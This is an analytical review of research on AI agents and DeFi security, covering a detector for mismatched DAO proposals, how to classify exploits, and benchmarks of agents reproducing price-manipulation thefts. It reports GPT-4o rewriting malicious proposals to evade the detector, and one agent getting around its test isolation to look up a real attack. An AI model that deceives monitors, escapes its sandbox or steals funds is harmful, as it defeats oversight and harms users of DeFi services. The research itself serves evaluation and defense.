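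Another line of work uses AI to catch dishonest proposals. Voters mostly read the description, but the blockchain runs the code, and the two may not match. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that compares them. It runs each proposal on a forked chain to see what the code would do, then has a language model look for a passage in the description that accounts for each action. For risky actions, such as moving money or changing who controls a contract, the description must specify an address, an amount or a named operation.

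On 3,864 proposals that two experts had labelled, the system caught 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. In a smaller test on 144 proposals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught 35% of the mismatches when asked only whether a proposal did anything malicious or hidden, and 86% when it had to find support for each action.

Cai and colleagues also ran the system on 10,190 proposals that DAOs had already executed. It flagged 671, and manual review confirmed 544 as mismatches. Of these, 69 showed clear malicious intent and the other 475 were careless. One of the malicious proposals moved 90 ETH out of the DAO Aggregated Finance, and its entire description was the letter "a". The system's accuracy on the labelled proposals may not carry over to this larger set, since the experts found mismatches in 23% of the labelled proposals but the system flagged fewer than 7% of the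 larger set.

The system addresses a real weakness. Cai and colleagues say that mismatches were central to 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs, with losses of about $201 million. If Beanstalk is one of the 26, as its proposal's false description suggests, it accounts for about 90% of those losses. But the attacker won the Beanstalk vote with a borrowed majority, so the description made no difference to the result.

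Cai and colleagues also ran a small test of AI as the attacker. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the descriptions of 84 malicious proposals to get past the system. An attempt succeeded only if it also fooled a simulated voter, played by the same model. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the attacking model was given the system's general method, and about 30% when it was given the system's exact instructions. The test measures how well the model writes a plausible cover story, which is one skill a takeover can require. A current model might do better.

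Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the content of a proposal and cannot bypass voting thresholds or delays. To see what a proposal would do, their simulation makes accounts that have voted before vote in favour, so every proposal gets a majority automatically. That is a sensible way to inspect code, but it leaves out how to get the votes, which is what the Compound attackers had to work out.

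*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (July 2026), a research program for the Cardano blockchain, proposes a simulation that comes closer to a real test. Attackers would coordinate to manipulate votes while other agents delegate, vote or ignore the proposals. Some of the agents would learn from experience or reason with a language model. Researchers could then rerun the same history with changes such as raising the approval threshold from 67% to 75% or lowering turnout to 15%. An AI attacker would face opponents who can respond, but the results would mean little unless the simulated voters were about as inattentive as real ones.

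## Where does a software bug end and a mechanism-level exploit begin?

The fee-sharing service described earlier was open to theft because a programmer had left out a check, whereas the takeover at Compound needed no faulty code. Those two are easy to classify, but many attacks on DeFi fall in between, and researchers classify them in conflicting ways. Some look at whether the attack fits in one transaction, others at which economic assumption it breaks or at the smallest code change that would have stopped it. The choice affects what a test of AI measures, because an agent that does well on "price manipulation" may have solved different problems depending on who labelled the cases.

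### Attacks that cost nothing to fail

Werner and colleagues distinguish technical exploits from economic ones by whether the attacker can carry them out atomically, meaning either in one transaction or in a bundle that the blockchain runs together in a fixed order. An exploit is technical if this is possible. It is economic if the attacker has to act at several points in time, without controlling what happens in between. A failed technical exploit costs the attacker the network fee, whereas an economic exploit has upfront costs, a chance of failure, and a risk that the attacker has misjudged how the market will respond.

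The same attack idea can be a technical exploit in one case and an economic exploit in another. If a lender uses the latest price in a pool, an attacker can distort that price and borrow against it before anyone can react, which is a technical exploit. If the lender uses a time-weighted average instead, the attacker has to keep the price distorted for a while, which makes the exploit economic.

Two thefts that both relied on distorted prices fall on opposite sides of the line between technical and economic exploits. In October 2020 the investment service Harvest lost $33.8 million to an attacker who used a flash loan to distort the price at which Harvest valued deposits. That attack was atomic, so it counts as technical. At the lender Inverse Finance, the attacker distorted a price and borrowed against it one block later, before arbitrage bots had corrected it. Someone else could have ruined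 the attack during that block, so Werner and colleagues use it as an example of market manipulation, which they class as economic.

They treat votes the same way. A DAO takeover is a technical exploit if the DAO's rules allow someone to propose, approve and execute a change within one transaction. A timelock makes it an economic exploit, though they warn that the delay often leaves the underlying incentives unchanged. The Beanstalk theft doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it happened in a single transaction but the proposal behind it had to wait a day in public.

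A flash loan lasts for one transaction, so most flash-loan attacks are technical under this definition. Werner and colleagues list 28 technical exploits between February 2020 and October 2021. Ten distorted a price within one transaction, one used a vote, 13 exploited logical bugs, and four used reentrancy, in which an attacker calls back into a contract before it has finished updating its records.

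This weakens the common claim that flash-loan attacks require reasoning about incentives. Nobody else acts during the transaction, so the attacker doesn't need to predict what another person will want or do. The pool, the lender and the flash-loan provider are all programs with fixed rules, and the attacker can rehearse against a copy of the blockchain as often as necessary. The attacker then has to find a set of calls that ends in a profit, and conventional software can do some of that searching. FlashSyn, a tool published in 2024, generates flash-loan attacks automatically without a language model.

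Still, someone has to notice that a lender treats a number in a pool as a token's value, and that a large trade would change the number without changing the value. That takes some understanding of what prices are for. The lender's designers also had to think about incentives, because their job was to work out what a stranger would do if given the chance, whereas the attacker is that stranger and doesn't need to work this out.

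Attackers do compete with bots that watch the transactions waiting to enter a blockchain and copy any that would make money. An attacker with a working plan can therefore lose the profit to a faster rival. A forked chain has no such bots, so an agent's success there shows that it understands the finance and can search well, but is little evidence that it can anticipate an opponent.

### When the price is only a symptom

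In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which economic assumption an attack violated, regardless of how long it took. They think the usual label, price manipulation, describes the visible effect and often misses the cause. They use the wider term economic-state manipulation. An economic state is any value or relation in a service that affects who ends up with what, such as a price, an exchange rate, the balances in a pool or the reward a user is owed.

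Their definition has three requirements. An economically sensitive operation, such as a loan, must go through. A condition, Φ, that should hold for that operation must be false. The result must also differ from what the operation would have produced if Φ had held, by more than a threshold that depends on the service.

Wu and colleagues assembled 276 attacks that met the definition, from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of about $524 million. Of these, 177 came from the public collection DeFiHackLabs and 99 from earlier research datasets. Kou and Shen found 149 attacks labelled as price or oracle manipulation in DeFiHackLabs, even though their count runs seven months later, so the wider definition clearly covers a good deal more. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 1,283 serious flaws reported on Code4rena, a site where auditors compete to find problems in contracts, and kept 91 that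 met the definition.

| Category | What the service wrongly relies on | Attacks (of 276) | Audit findings (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-source trust | The price it reads reflects what the asset is worth | 93 | 39 |
| Protocol-internal accounting | Its own books are right | 54 | 31 |
| Pool and liquidity state | Pool balances and deposit shares change only in the proper ways | 101 | 5 |
| Execution-time protection | The result has a limit and the figures are up to date | 28 | 16 |

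Price-source trust is the category closest to the examples so far. It has three subcategories: services that read a live pool price directly, oracles that combine or check their prices badly, and services that rely on a fixed or outdated price. EGD Finance, in the first group, used a pool's current price to calculate token rewards, and an attacker distorted the pool to collect too many tokens.

In the accounting category, the service's own calculations are wrong, even though every outside price can be correct. The service may use a bad conversion rate between the claims it has issued and the assets that back them, misvalue a bundle of assets, or credit a reward or a debt to the wrong user. The lender Onyx had a flawed conversion rate. Tokens donated to Onyx raised the value of the deposit receipts already in circulation, and an attacker used the inflated receipts to borrow too much.

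The pool category covers damage to an automated market maker's state. Tokens may leave a pool without a trade or withdrawal, deposit shares may stop matching what the pool holds, or the recorded balances may differ from the real ones. The pool's price then moves, often by a lot, but only as a result of this damage.

A contract lacks execution-time protection if, for example, it trades without setting a minimum it will accept in return, or makes a decision using a figure it hasn't updated yet. The lending service Kashi checked whether a borrower was solvent using an old exchange rate before fetching the new one.

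The counts support the argument about symptoms, since only a third of the attacks came from misplaced trust in a price source. The same pattern appears in the 95 attacks that other researchers had collected under the narrower name of price manipulation, in the dataset for the detection tool DeFiScope. Wu and colleagues classified 32 of these under price-source trust and 39 under pool and liquidity state. A tool that looks mainly for suspicious prices is therefore likely to miss many attacks, which is one reason the best of seven detectors caught only about half of the 276.

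Attacks and audit findings also differ sharply. One subcategory, in which a token's own code changes the balances of a pool, accounts for 72 of the attacks and hardly any of the audit findings. Wu and colleagues suggest that security-conscious projects have learned to avoid the problem. Another possible explanation is that the people who launch such tokens rarely pay for an audit.

The taxonomy's categories, though, contain both bugs and mechanism-level exploits. For example, the contract for the token LUME never checked who was calling it, so anyone could destroy tokens that belonged to someone else, including those in the token's trading pool. An attacker destroyed some of the pool's tokens, which distorted its price. Wu and colleagues count this as economic-state manipulation, and it did work through a price, but the fix is to add a missing permission check, much as in the fee-sharing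 service.

They had tried to avoid such cases by excluding incidents clearly caused by ordinary weaknesses, such as missing access checks. Deciding which incidents were clear took judgement. Two researchers sorted the cases independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They acknowledge that other people might have sorted the complex cases differently.

### The smallest fix

Huang and colleagues give each of the 541 attacks in CyberChainBench one of five labels, based on what is wrong in the code. Accounting errors make up 32%, price manipulation 23%, access control 18%, input validation (accepting harmful input without checking it) 17% and reentrancy 9%. If two labels could apply, they choose the one that matches the smallest code change that would fix the flaw. A missing permission check that lets somebody distort a price therefore counts as access control.

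This is a practical rule for a benchmark that also requires agents to write patches, but it tends to classify mixed cases as bugs. A flaw in the SafeMoon token, very similar to LUME's, let an attacker destroy other people's tokens and make $8.6 million. Huang and colleagues label it input validation, an ordinary coding error, while the other dataset lists LUME's as an economic attack.

They describe the five types as mutually exclusive and say that sorting attacks into them requires no subjective judgement. That seems too strong. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 drafted their annotations, and human reviewers corrected 141 inconsistencies in the labels for type and faulty function. Some corrections concerned the name of the faulty function, but others came from the unclear boundary between price manipulation and accounting errors.

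Price manipulation and accounting errors are defined differently, but an accounting error can look like price manipulation in the transaction record. Price manipulation means that a contract relies on a price that somebody can distort within one transaction. An accounting error means that the contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is wrong, regardless of outside prices. Suppose a contract rounds a number the wrong way during a trade, and an attacker uses a flash loan to turn the rounding error into a large profit. The arithmetic is at fault, but the transaction record shows a huge loan, lopsided trades and a strange price.

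Models also have trouble classifying exploits at this boundary. The best one tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, named the right type 56.4% of the time. The most common mistake, across all the configurations tested, was to call an accounting error price manipulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "genuine ambiguity", which is fair for cases like the rounding error. But the same mistake could also occur if models answer "price manipulation" whenever a case involves a pool and a large loan. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

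The ambiguity affects the scores because an agent gets credit for detecting a flaw only if the type and function it reports both match the official answer. An agent that understood the rounding error but called it price manipulation would get zero.

A deeper problem with sorting attacks by their smallest fix is that nearly everything in DeFi can be fixed in code, including the voting rules. Compound's members could have written code to extend any vote in which support surged in the last half hour. So having a code fix doesn't make something a bug. It matters more whether the fix would restore what the author meant to write or change it.

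### Two loans against a bad price

Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, lost money in July 2026 after a flaw in its oracle's software let in a false price. The attack depended on that flaw, since the false price wouldn't have reached the lender if the software had worked as its author intended. From the lender's side, the attack still looks like oracle manipulation, because it made loans based on the false price its oracle reported.

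In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets without exploiting any comparable flaw. He traded with himself to drive up the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, and then borrowed against contracts whose value followed that price. The platform measured his collateral and lent against it as designed. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

A jury disagreed and in 2024 convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge also vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which left the Justice Department free to retry them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

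The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports the judge's reasoning that Mango had no terms of service and that the trial produced no evidence that users had to promise to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could as easily have been called something else. Prosecutors had argued that by pressing the button, Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had automatically measured the collateral's actual value, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

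That last point is hard to dismiss, because MNGO really was trading at the high price when Mango read it. Whether the price was "false" depends on whether "price" means what somebody is paying now or what buyers who weren't trading with themselves would pay.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief on December 22, 2025. They say the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. They also argue that a self-executing service isn't special, because banks approve loans by computer too, and because the people who ran Mango could pause it, as they did once the money was gone. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

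Even if the acquittal stands, it wouldn't make every such trade lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what Mango's code allowed was relevant only to conduct on Mango. The court judged the trades that moved MNGO on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. A defendant could therefore have a defense to the charge over the loan but still have no defense to the charge of manipulating the price.

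In September 2026 a prosecutor told a Manhattan jury that a cybersecurity consultant had stolen about $53 million by exploiting software bugs at the exchange Uranium Finance. According to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*, the defence argued that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". This defence disputed who carried out the exploit, whereas Eisenberg's disputed whether his actions were wrong. Two trials can't establish a pattern, but the contrast is what one would expect if a bug makes it harder to argue that the system was meant to work that way.

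### A usable test

The cases suggest that an exploit is mechanism-level when the attack would still work if every line of code did what its author intended. Otherwise, the attacker exploited a software bug.

The attacks on the fee-sharing service, LUME and SafeMoon all fail once the missing check is in place. The attack on Bonzo Lend also fails, provided "every line" includes the oracle's software as well as the lender's, because a correctly written lender can still be exploited through a bug in software it relies on. The attacks on Harvest, Mango and Compound still work. So does the attack on Beanstalk, because its emergency rule counted the votes exactly as written.

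The test works only if "intended" refers to what the author meant a line of code to do, such as read the price in a certain pool, and not to what they hoped to achieve by it, such as knowing what a token is worth. No author intends to be robbed, so under the broader meaning every theft would involve a bug. One way to apply the test would be to show the author the line without mentioning an attack. The line is a bug if the author calls it a mistake at that point, but the mechanism is weak if they defend the line and change their mind only after learning what an attacker with a very large loan could do.

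Some cases will remain unclear. Kashi's developer surely meant to check solvency against the current exchange rate, so failing to do so was a bug. Onyx is harder to classify because its developer may never have considered whether a gift should count towards the value of a deposit receipt, in which case there is no intention to judge the code against. Even the Mango appeal is partly a dispute over whether to look for the intention in the program or in the user guide. A benchmark could have two people apply the test independently and report the cases they disagree on as a separate group.

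The test also doesn't distinguish an exploit from hard dealing. Werner and colleagues think the collapse of the stablecoin Terra is better described as a currency run than as a security exploit, since it broke the economic limits of the design without necessarily abusing any contract. They also mention Cream, a lending service whose voters approved large amounts of very risky collateral in which those voters had an outside stake, which arguably benefited them at Cream's expense. All the code may have worked in both cases, and whether either was an attack depends on what the participants owed each other.

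Surviving the test also doesn't mean that an attack was difficult or involved much strategy. A rounding error is a bug, but turning one into money can take a lot of financial skill. Harvest's weakness was in its mechanism, but its attacker didn't have to guess how anyone would respond. It therefore makes sense to ask about atomicity separately. An agent that reproduced the Harvest attack would show that it can find a weakness in code that works as intended. To reproduce the Compound takeover, it would also have to guess how many members would bother to vote against the same proposer a third time.

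## What happened when an AI agent was tested on price manipulation alone?

The theft from Harvest was a price manipulation attack, the type Park and Gleason asked an AI agent to reproduce. Their experiment, published in April 2026, is the closest public test of whether an agent can profit from a manipulable price. They wanted to know how easily a non-expert could do this with an ordinary, publicly available agent.

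The agent's success depended heavily on what it could read. Across 20 past attacks, it made a profit in 10 when it could look up records of what the real attackers had done, in 2 when it couldn't, and in 14 when it was given written guidance drawn from the same attacks.

### The setup

Park and Gleason started with the Ethereum incidents that DeFiHackLabs labels as price manipulation and removed a few that didn't belong, which left 20. They chose Ethereum because it has the most services with large sums at stake and a complicated history of attacks. Such services tend to attract more auditors, so these cases may be harder than average.

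The 20 cases are a small share of the price manipulation cases in the collection, and they probably have a mixture of causes. Wu and colleagues found that cases labeled as price manipulation often have other causes, so some of the 20 may well involve a bug in a service's own accounting.

Park and Gleason tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. For each case, they gave it the target contract's address, a forked chain, standard programming tools and a way to fetch source code. They told it to look for a price manipulation flaw in that contract and write a working attack. They didn't tell it how the flaw worked or which other contracts the real attack had involved. They ran its attack on the forked chain and counted it as a success if the simulated profit exceeded $100.

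That is a low bar, because an agent that made $150 from a weakness that had cost a service $1 million would pass. The scores therefore measure how often the agent found some way to profit, and are weak evidence of how much it could have stolen.

The publisher, a16z, has a stake in the subject. Its staff profile *Matt Gleason* describes Gleason as a security engineer who helps the firm's portfolio companies protect their systems. By late October 2026 the firm had dropped "crypto" from the name of its flagship crypto fund, but Tomlin (2026), in *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk*, reports that it intends to keep investing in the sector. Investors in DeFi would presumably be glad to hear that AI agents struggle with these attacks. But Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, also written for a16z, describe business opportunities in protecting software that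 attackers can now exploit cheaply, so the firm's interests are mixed. Park and Gleason also explained in detail a mistake that had made their first result five times too high, which counts in their favour.

### Three scores

The agent succeeded in 10 of 20 cases on the first run, but it had not worked out these attacks by itself. The service that supplied source code also listed transactions, including those made after the point where the forked chain was frozen. The agent searched these transactions, found the real attack and based its own version on it.

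The 10 successes therefore measure how well the agent could adapt an attack it was able to study. Even with that advantage, it failed in the other half of the cases. The leak also shows that freezing a blockchain doesn't make a test fair if the agent can still look up what happened next.

Park and Gleason then restricted the agent to source code and the frozen chain. It succeeded in 2 of 20 cases, so it failed in at least eight of the ten where it had succeeded earlier. Of the three scores, this one best measures what an off-the-shelf agent could do unaided in spring 2026.

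The unaided score of 2 out of 20 may even slightly overstate the agent's ability. Some of the attacks may have been in GPT-5.4's training data, because the test included cases from before its training cutoff. The agent also once got around the test's isolation and learned about a real attack. Park and Gleason then closed the gap, but they don't say whether that case counted towards any of the scores. If it was one of the two unaided successes, the true result would be 1 out of 20.

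For the last score, Park and Gleason analysed all 20 incidents, sorted the weaknesses into general patterns and gave the agent written guidance on them. They worded the patterns broadly to avoid describing any single case, but the guidance still covered every type of weakness in the test. With it, the agent succeeded in 14 of 20 cases.

They meant this as a ceiling, reasoning that if the agent still failed with the answers built into its guidance, a lack of knowledge couldn't be the whole problem. The score doesn't predict how the agent would do on new attacks, because nobody can write guidance from an attack that hasn't happened yet. To estimate how much guidance would help on new cases, they would have had to write it from some of the incidents and test the agent on the others. They say they don't know whether the guidance would carry over to other services.

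It might carry over to some extent, since attackers reuse ideas. In that case, GPT-5.4's success rate on an unfamiliar attack of this type would be between 10% and 70%, a range too wide to be very useful. The 70% ceiling also applies only to this agent with this guidance, and a stronger model might exceed it without any help.

Chance matters too with so few cases. The last column below shows which underlying success rates would be consistent with each score at the usual 95% confidence level, if the 20 cases were a random sample of similar attacks. (They weren't quite, because the test used every Ethereum case that fitted the label.)

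| What the agent had | Successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records of the real attacks | 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| Source code and a frozen chain only | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |
| Guidance drawn from the same attacks | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |

These ranges are wide, but the rise from 2 successes to 14 is too large to explain by luck. Both agents attempted the same cases, so the guided agent must have succeeded in at least 12 that the unguided agent failed, and it can have failed at most two that the unguided agent solved.

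### How the agent failed

Park and Gleason report that in every failed case, the agent correctly identified the main weakness but couldn't turn it into a profit. They describe three failures that they call representative, but don't say how many cases were of each kind.

In one case the agent worked out where the money would come from and how to raise the price, but missed a step that linked several parts of the attack. It compared the cost of raising the price with what it could earn in each market separately, and concluded that the attack would lose money. The real attacker had combined the parts in a way that made them worth far more together.

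In another case, the agent saw that it could inflate the value of an asset and searched for other assets to borrow against it, but it found very little and gave up. The real attacker had made money from a source that the agent didn't consider. On some runs, the agent stopped earlier because it wrongly decided that the price source was safe. It had tried one way of moving the price and seen that the service's defences largely cancelled the effect, but those defences didn't cover every way of moving the price.

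In the remaining failure, the agent had the right plan but rejected it. The service blocked any transaction that left its pool too unbalanced. On every run, the agent noticed this limit and calculated what it could earn without crossing it. It always concluded that the profit would be too low to be worth pursuing, although the real attacker had made a profit within the same limit.

In all three cases, the agent read the code well enough to find the manipulable price, and even the safeguard around it, but made errors about money. It misjudged which gains to set against which costs, where value could be taken out, and how much a restricted trade would earn. The missing check in the fee-sharing service involved hardly any of these judgments. If other failures were like these, GPT-5.4 was weakest at the part of the task that separates an economic attack from an ordinary bug.

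### Why a lower target made it more persistent

The agent's poor profit estimates also explain why it unexpectedly succeeded in more cases after Park and Gleason lowered the success threshold from $10,000 to $100. At the original threshold, the agent would roughly estimate what an attack could earn, decide that $10,000 was out of reach and stop looking, even in incidents where the actual damage was more than $1 million. At $100, the same agent pursued the same strategies for longer.

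Some increase was to be expected, because smaller profits now counted. But the agent's behaviour also changed, which means it was using the threshold to decide when to quit. Suppose an attack could earn $1 million, but the agent first estimates $5,000. With a target of $10,000, the agent has a reason to stop before discovering its error, whereas with a target of $100 it has a reason to continue and may find the real figure. An agent that estimated profits accurately would have pursued the attack under either target.

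Park and Gleason infer that some of the failures came from misjudged profits, not from a lack of capability. This is slightly too generous to the agent, because planning an attack includes judging whether it will be profitable. But a failure under a high threshold doesn't prove that the agent couldn't have managed the rest of the attack. They don't report how many successes the lower threshold added, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect also complicates comparisons between tests, because the agent may try harder under one threshold than another.

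### Is execution the bottleneck?

Park and Gleason conclude that finding a weakness and exploiting it are different abilities, and that the complexity of multi-step attacks, not a lack of knowledge, is what limits agents. ChainCatcher's *a16z research* (2026), a news item from April 29, relayed much the same conclusion, that agents can identify these weaknesses but are still limited at executing complex attacks. The experiment supports some of these conclusions better than others.

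The agent found the right weakness in every failed case, which suggests that finding weaknesses wasn't the problem. But it had been told which contract to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Every contract in the test had such a flaw, so the agent could never raise a false alarm, and it could name the general type without any analysis. It still needed some skill to find the particular price that somebody could distort. Even so, this kind of hint seems to help a lot. Huang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on past attacks of all types without saying what was wrong, and it named the right type of flaw in 54% of cases and the right function in 49%. The comparison is rough, because their scoring was strict about labels and their attacks were more varied. Still, the conclusion that the agent always finds the weakness is safe only for a contract that somebody already suspects of being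 open to price manipulation.

The claim that knowledge wasn't the bottleneck is weaker. The agent failed in 18 cases without guidance and in six with it, so missing knowledge seems to explain about two thirds of the failures. The fact that the guided agent still scored below 100% can support the claim only for the remaining third.

Even there, the evidence isn't conclusive, because the guidance described types of weakness in general terms and may have left out the one fact that a particular case required. Park and Gleason report that more case-specific guidance raised the success rate further, as one would expect if the agent still had something to learn. The missed combination of markets could be described as a failure to put a complex attack together or as a lack of knowledge, since an agent that had seen the trick before might have had no trouble with it.

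In *EvoPoC*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the same gap more closely by running an older model, GPT-5, five times on one real price manipulation case. The model recognized the weakness every time and correctly explained its cause in three runs, but it never found a workable strategy or produced a working attack. When the researchers supplied organized background knowledge, it found a strategy in all five runs and produced a working attack in four. In the remaining run, it had a sound strategy and failed only in carrying it out. In this case, the model mainly lacked ideas about how to profit from such a weakness.

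A single case proves little, especially one that Liang and colleagues chose to motivate their own system, with background knowledge selected to suit it. Their wider result is better evidence on whether knowledge from some attacks helps with others. The full system reproduced 85 of 88 past DeFi attacks, although they hadn't used those incidents to build its store of knowledge. Some of the attacks may have been in the underlying model's training data, and the system also had other aids, so the stored knowledge can't explain the whole result. Still, the result suggests that knowledge drawn from other attacks is useful.

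Scores did not fall steadily as attacks got longer, which suggests that the number of steps was not the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues graded their cases by difficulty and scored agents on the average share of the real attacker's profit they recovered. When told the type of flaw and where it was, GPT-5.4 scored 40% on easy cases, which take one step; 48% on medium cases, which usually take several and often involve flash loans; and 31% on hard cases, which are long attacks across several services. Agents typically made no money for a long time, then reached the full profit within a few more steps once they understood how the attack worked. This suggests that understanding the attack took longer than programming it.

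Other researchers disagree about the bottleneck too. OpenAI, the crypto investor Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026 and concluded that the main difficulty was discovering flaws. Peng and colleagues rejected this after all 110 of their attempts at exploiting fresh incidents failed. EVMbench took its flaws from audit contests, most of them held before the models' release, whereas the fresh incidents involved live services with many outside connections. Agents may well find a familiar flaw easy to exploit once somebody points it out, but still struggle with an unfamiliar service.

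Peng and colleagues also report that hints from people raised one agent's exploitation score on EVMbench from 65% to 96%, so information helped there too. In their own test, only some of the common causes of failure were problems with execution. Agents commonly failed because they didn't know enough about the other contracts involved, gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't connect the steps.

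The bottleneck is probably better described as planning than execution. In the failures Park and Gleason describe, the agent spotted the weakness but failed before it had a plan worth carrying out, and none of the failures came from coding a good strategy badly. Knowledge of past attacks made planning much easier, but the agent still had to judge how much an unfamiliar attack would earn.

### Later models

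Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 20 cases. Park and Gleason said they planned to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once they had access. That model has shown some promise on attacks like these. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found it was the only model they tested that could exploit the flaw behind the January 2026 theft from Makina. Wu and colleagues count that theft as economic-state manipulation.

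Huang and colleagues came closest to a repeat by comparing GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5, in the same agent. When told the type of flaw and the faulty function, GPT-5.4 recovered 43% of the real attackers' profit on average and GPT-5.5 recovered 44%. The cases included every type of flaw, and there is no separate exploitation score for price manipulation, so the newer model could have improved on price manipulation and got worse on other flaws.

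GPT-5.4's 43% also looks much better than its 2 successes in 20. One likely reason is the extra information about each flaw. Another is the choice of cases, since 42% of the attacks in the full benchmark were rated easy and more than half were on blockchains other than Ethereum. The 43% is also an average share of profit rather than a success rate, so an agent gets partial credit for taking part of the money.

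Ezra and Zhang argued in November 2026 that turning a flaw into a working exploit had been the bottleneck in hacking, and that this work became cheap in 2025 and 2026. They were writing about software in general, but if the same is true of price manipulation, April's result of 2 out of 20 is already out of date. Testing this would require a rerun with different attacks, because the training data of newer models may include Park and Gleason's account of where the agent went wrong.

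## How do agents score on benchmarks that mix these attacks with ordinary bugs?

SCONE-bench (December 2025), EVMbench (February 2026) and CyberChainBench (June 2026) are three public benchmarks that cover many more attacks than Park and Gleason's 20 and compare more models. All three mix price manipulation with ordinary bugs such as missing checks and rounding errors, and none has a published exploitation score for price manipulation alone. The best overall scores range from 44% to 100%, partly because the benchmarks differ so much in how much help the agent gets and what counts as success.

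None of the three benchmarks appears to have public scores for models released since June 2026, so these results are for models that newer ones have surpassed.

### Replaying past thefts for money

Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench in the same project that turned up the fee-sharing bug. It contains 405 contracts from DeFiHackLabs that attackers exploited on Ethereum and two similar blockchains between 2020 and 2025. Three language models judged whether an agent could carry out each theft, and a person decided when they disagreed. This screening excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

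The agent receives the contract's source code, its balances and settings, information about where its tokens trade, and a tool that finds the best route for swapping tokens. Nobody tells it what kind of flaw to look for. It passes if it ends with a small profit.

Some of this help matters more for price attacks than for bugs. On Ethereum, the agent's starting balance was worth well over a billion dollars at 2025 prices, so it can push the price in almost any pool without arranging a flash loan. The routing tool also handles part of the trading. A large balance does little to make a missing permission check easier to exploit.

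Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. A contract counted as exploited if any model succeeded on any attempt, so no single model exploited more than 51%.

The models' training data may include accounts of many of these thefts. Only 34 of the contracts lost money after March 1, 2025, the cutoff Xiao and colleagues used for most of the models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 has a later cutoff, so it attempted only the 20 most recent and exploited 13 of them, for $3.7 million. A year earlier, agents could exploit about 2% of the post-cutoff cases.

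Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, and the remaining 17 thefts averaged about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from one of the two, the token FPC, and about $200,000 in total from its 12 other successes. The other contract, WebKeyDAO, lost money in March 2025 because of misconfigured parameters, which seems more like a configuration mistake than a weakness in the mechanism.

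FPC may have been closer to an economic attack, since Opus 4.5 profited by draining pools that listed the token, and many attacks on such pools start from a token whose code upsets the pool's balances. But Xiao and colleagues don't sort their cases by type of flaw, so it's unclear whether FPC was one of those attacks.

Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars stolen to a success rate because attackers care about money. Dollars are a sensible measure of potential harm, but a poor measure of how hard the reasoning was. They compared the amount stolen with several measures of code complexity for 48 of the contracts and found almost no correlation. For example, the options service Hegic lost $104 million through fairly simple code. The amount stolen seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held.

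Xiao and colleagues treat SCONE-bench as a lower bound on the economic impact of hacking skill in general. They think it shares "control-flow reasoning, boundary analysis, and programming fluency" with other hacking. Their list doesn't include working out what a distorted price is worth to an attacker.

### Twelve thefts from 2026

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026, which was after every model's training cutoff. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. As before, each model had eight attempts per contract.

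Two of the contracts were especially hard. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit, and only Mythos Preview could exploit Makina.

Truebit's flaw was an integer overflow. A program stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space can wrap around to a small number. The programmer clearly didn't intend this, so the flaw counts as a software bug, even if profiting from it took some skill.

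Makina is the more interesting case for economic mechanisms, because Wu and colleagues class it as economic-state manipulation. They put the loss at $5.1 million. If Mythos Preview took roughly what the real attacker did, Makina accounts for about a seventh of the $35 million.

Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much of the $35 million came from attacks of this kind. The three largest attacks from 2026 in their dataset, which runs to March, were on Makina, Moonwell's lending service ($1.8 million) and Curve's lending service ($240,000). Every other attack from those months took less than about $106,000. Even if all three were among the 12 cases, they would add up to only $7.1 million, or a fifth of the total. The estimate could be too low if the agent took more than the real attackers, or if some of the 12 thefts happened after March. Still, most of the money probably came from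 other flaws. Truebit may well account for a large part of it, but Cheng and colleagues report only the total.

The success on Makina therefore matters more than the $35 million. Park and Gleason told their agent to look for a price manipulation flaw. Mythos Preview had no such hint, and it worked out from the contract how to profit from an attack that it can't have memorized. But this is only one success, which on its own is compatible with any underlying success rate above about 3%. Wu and colleagues' category also includes some ordinary bugs, so the label doesn't prove that the code worked as its author intended.

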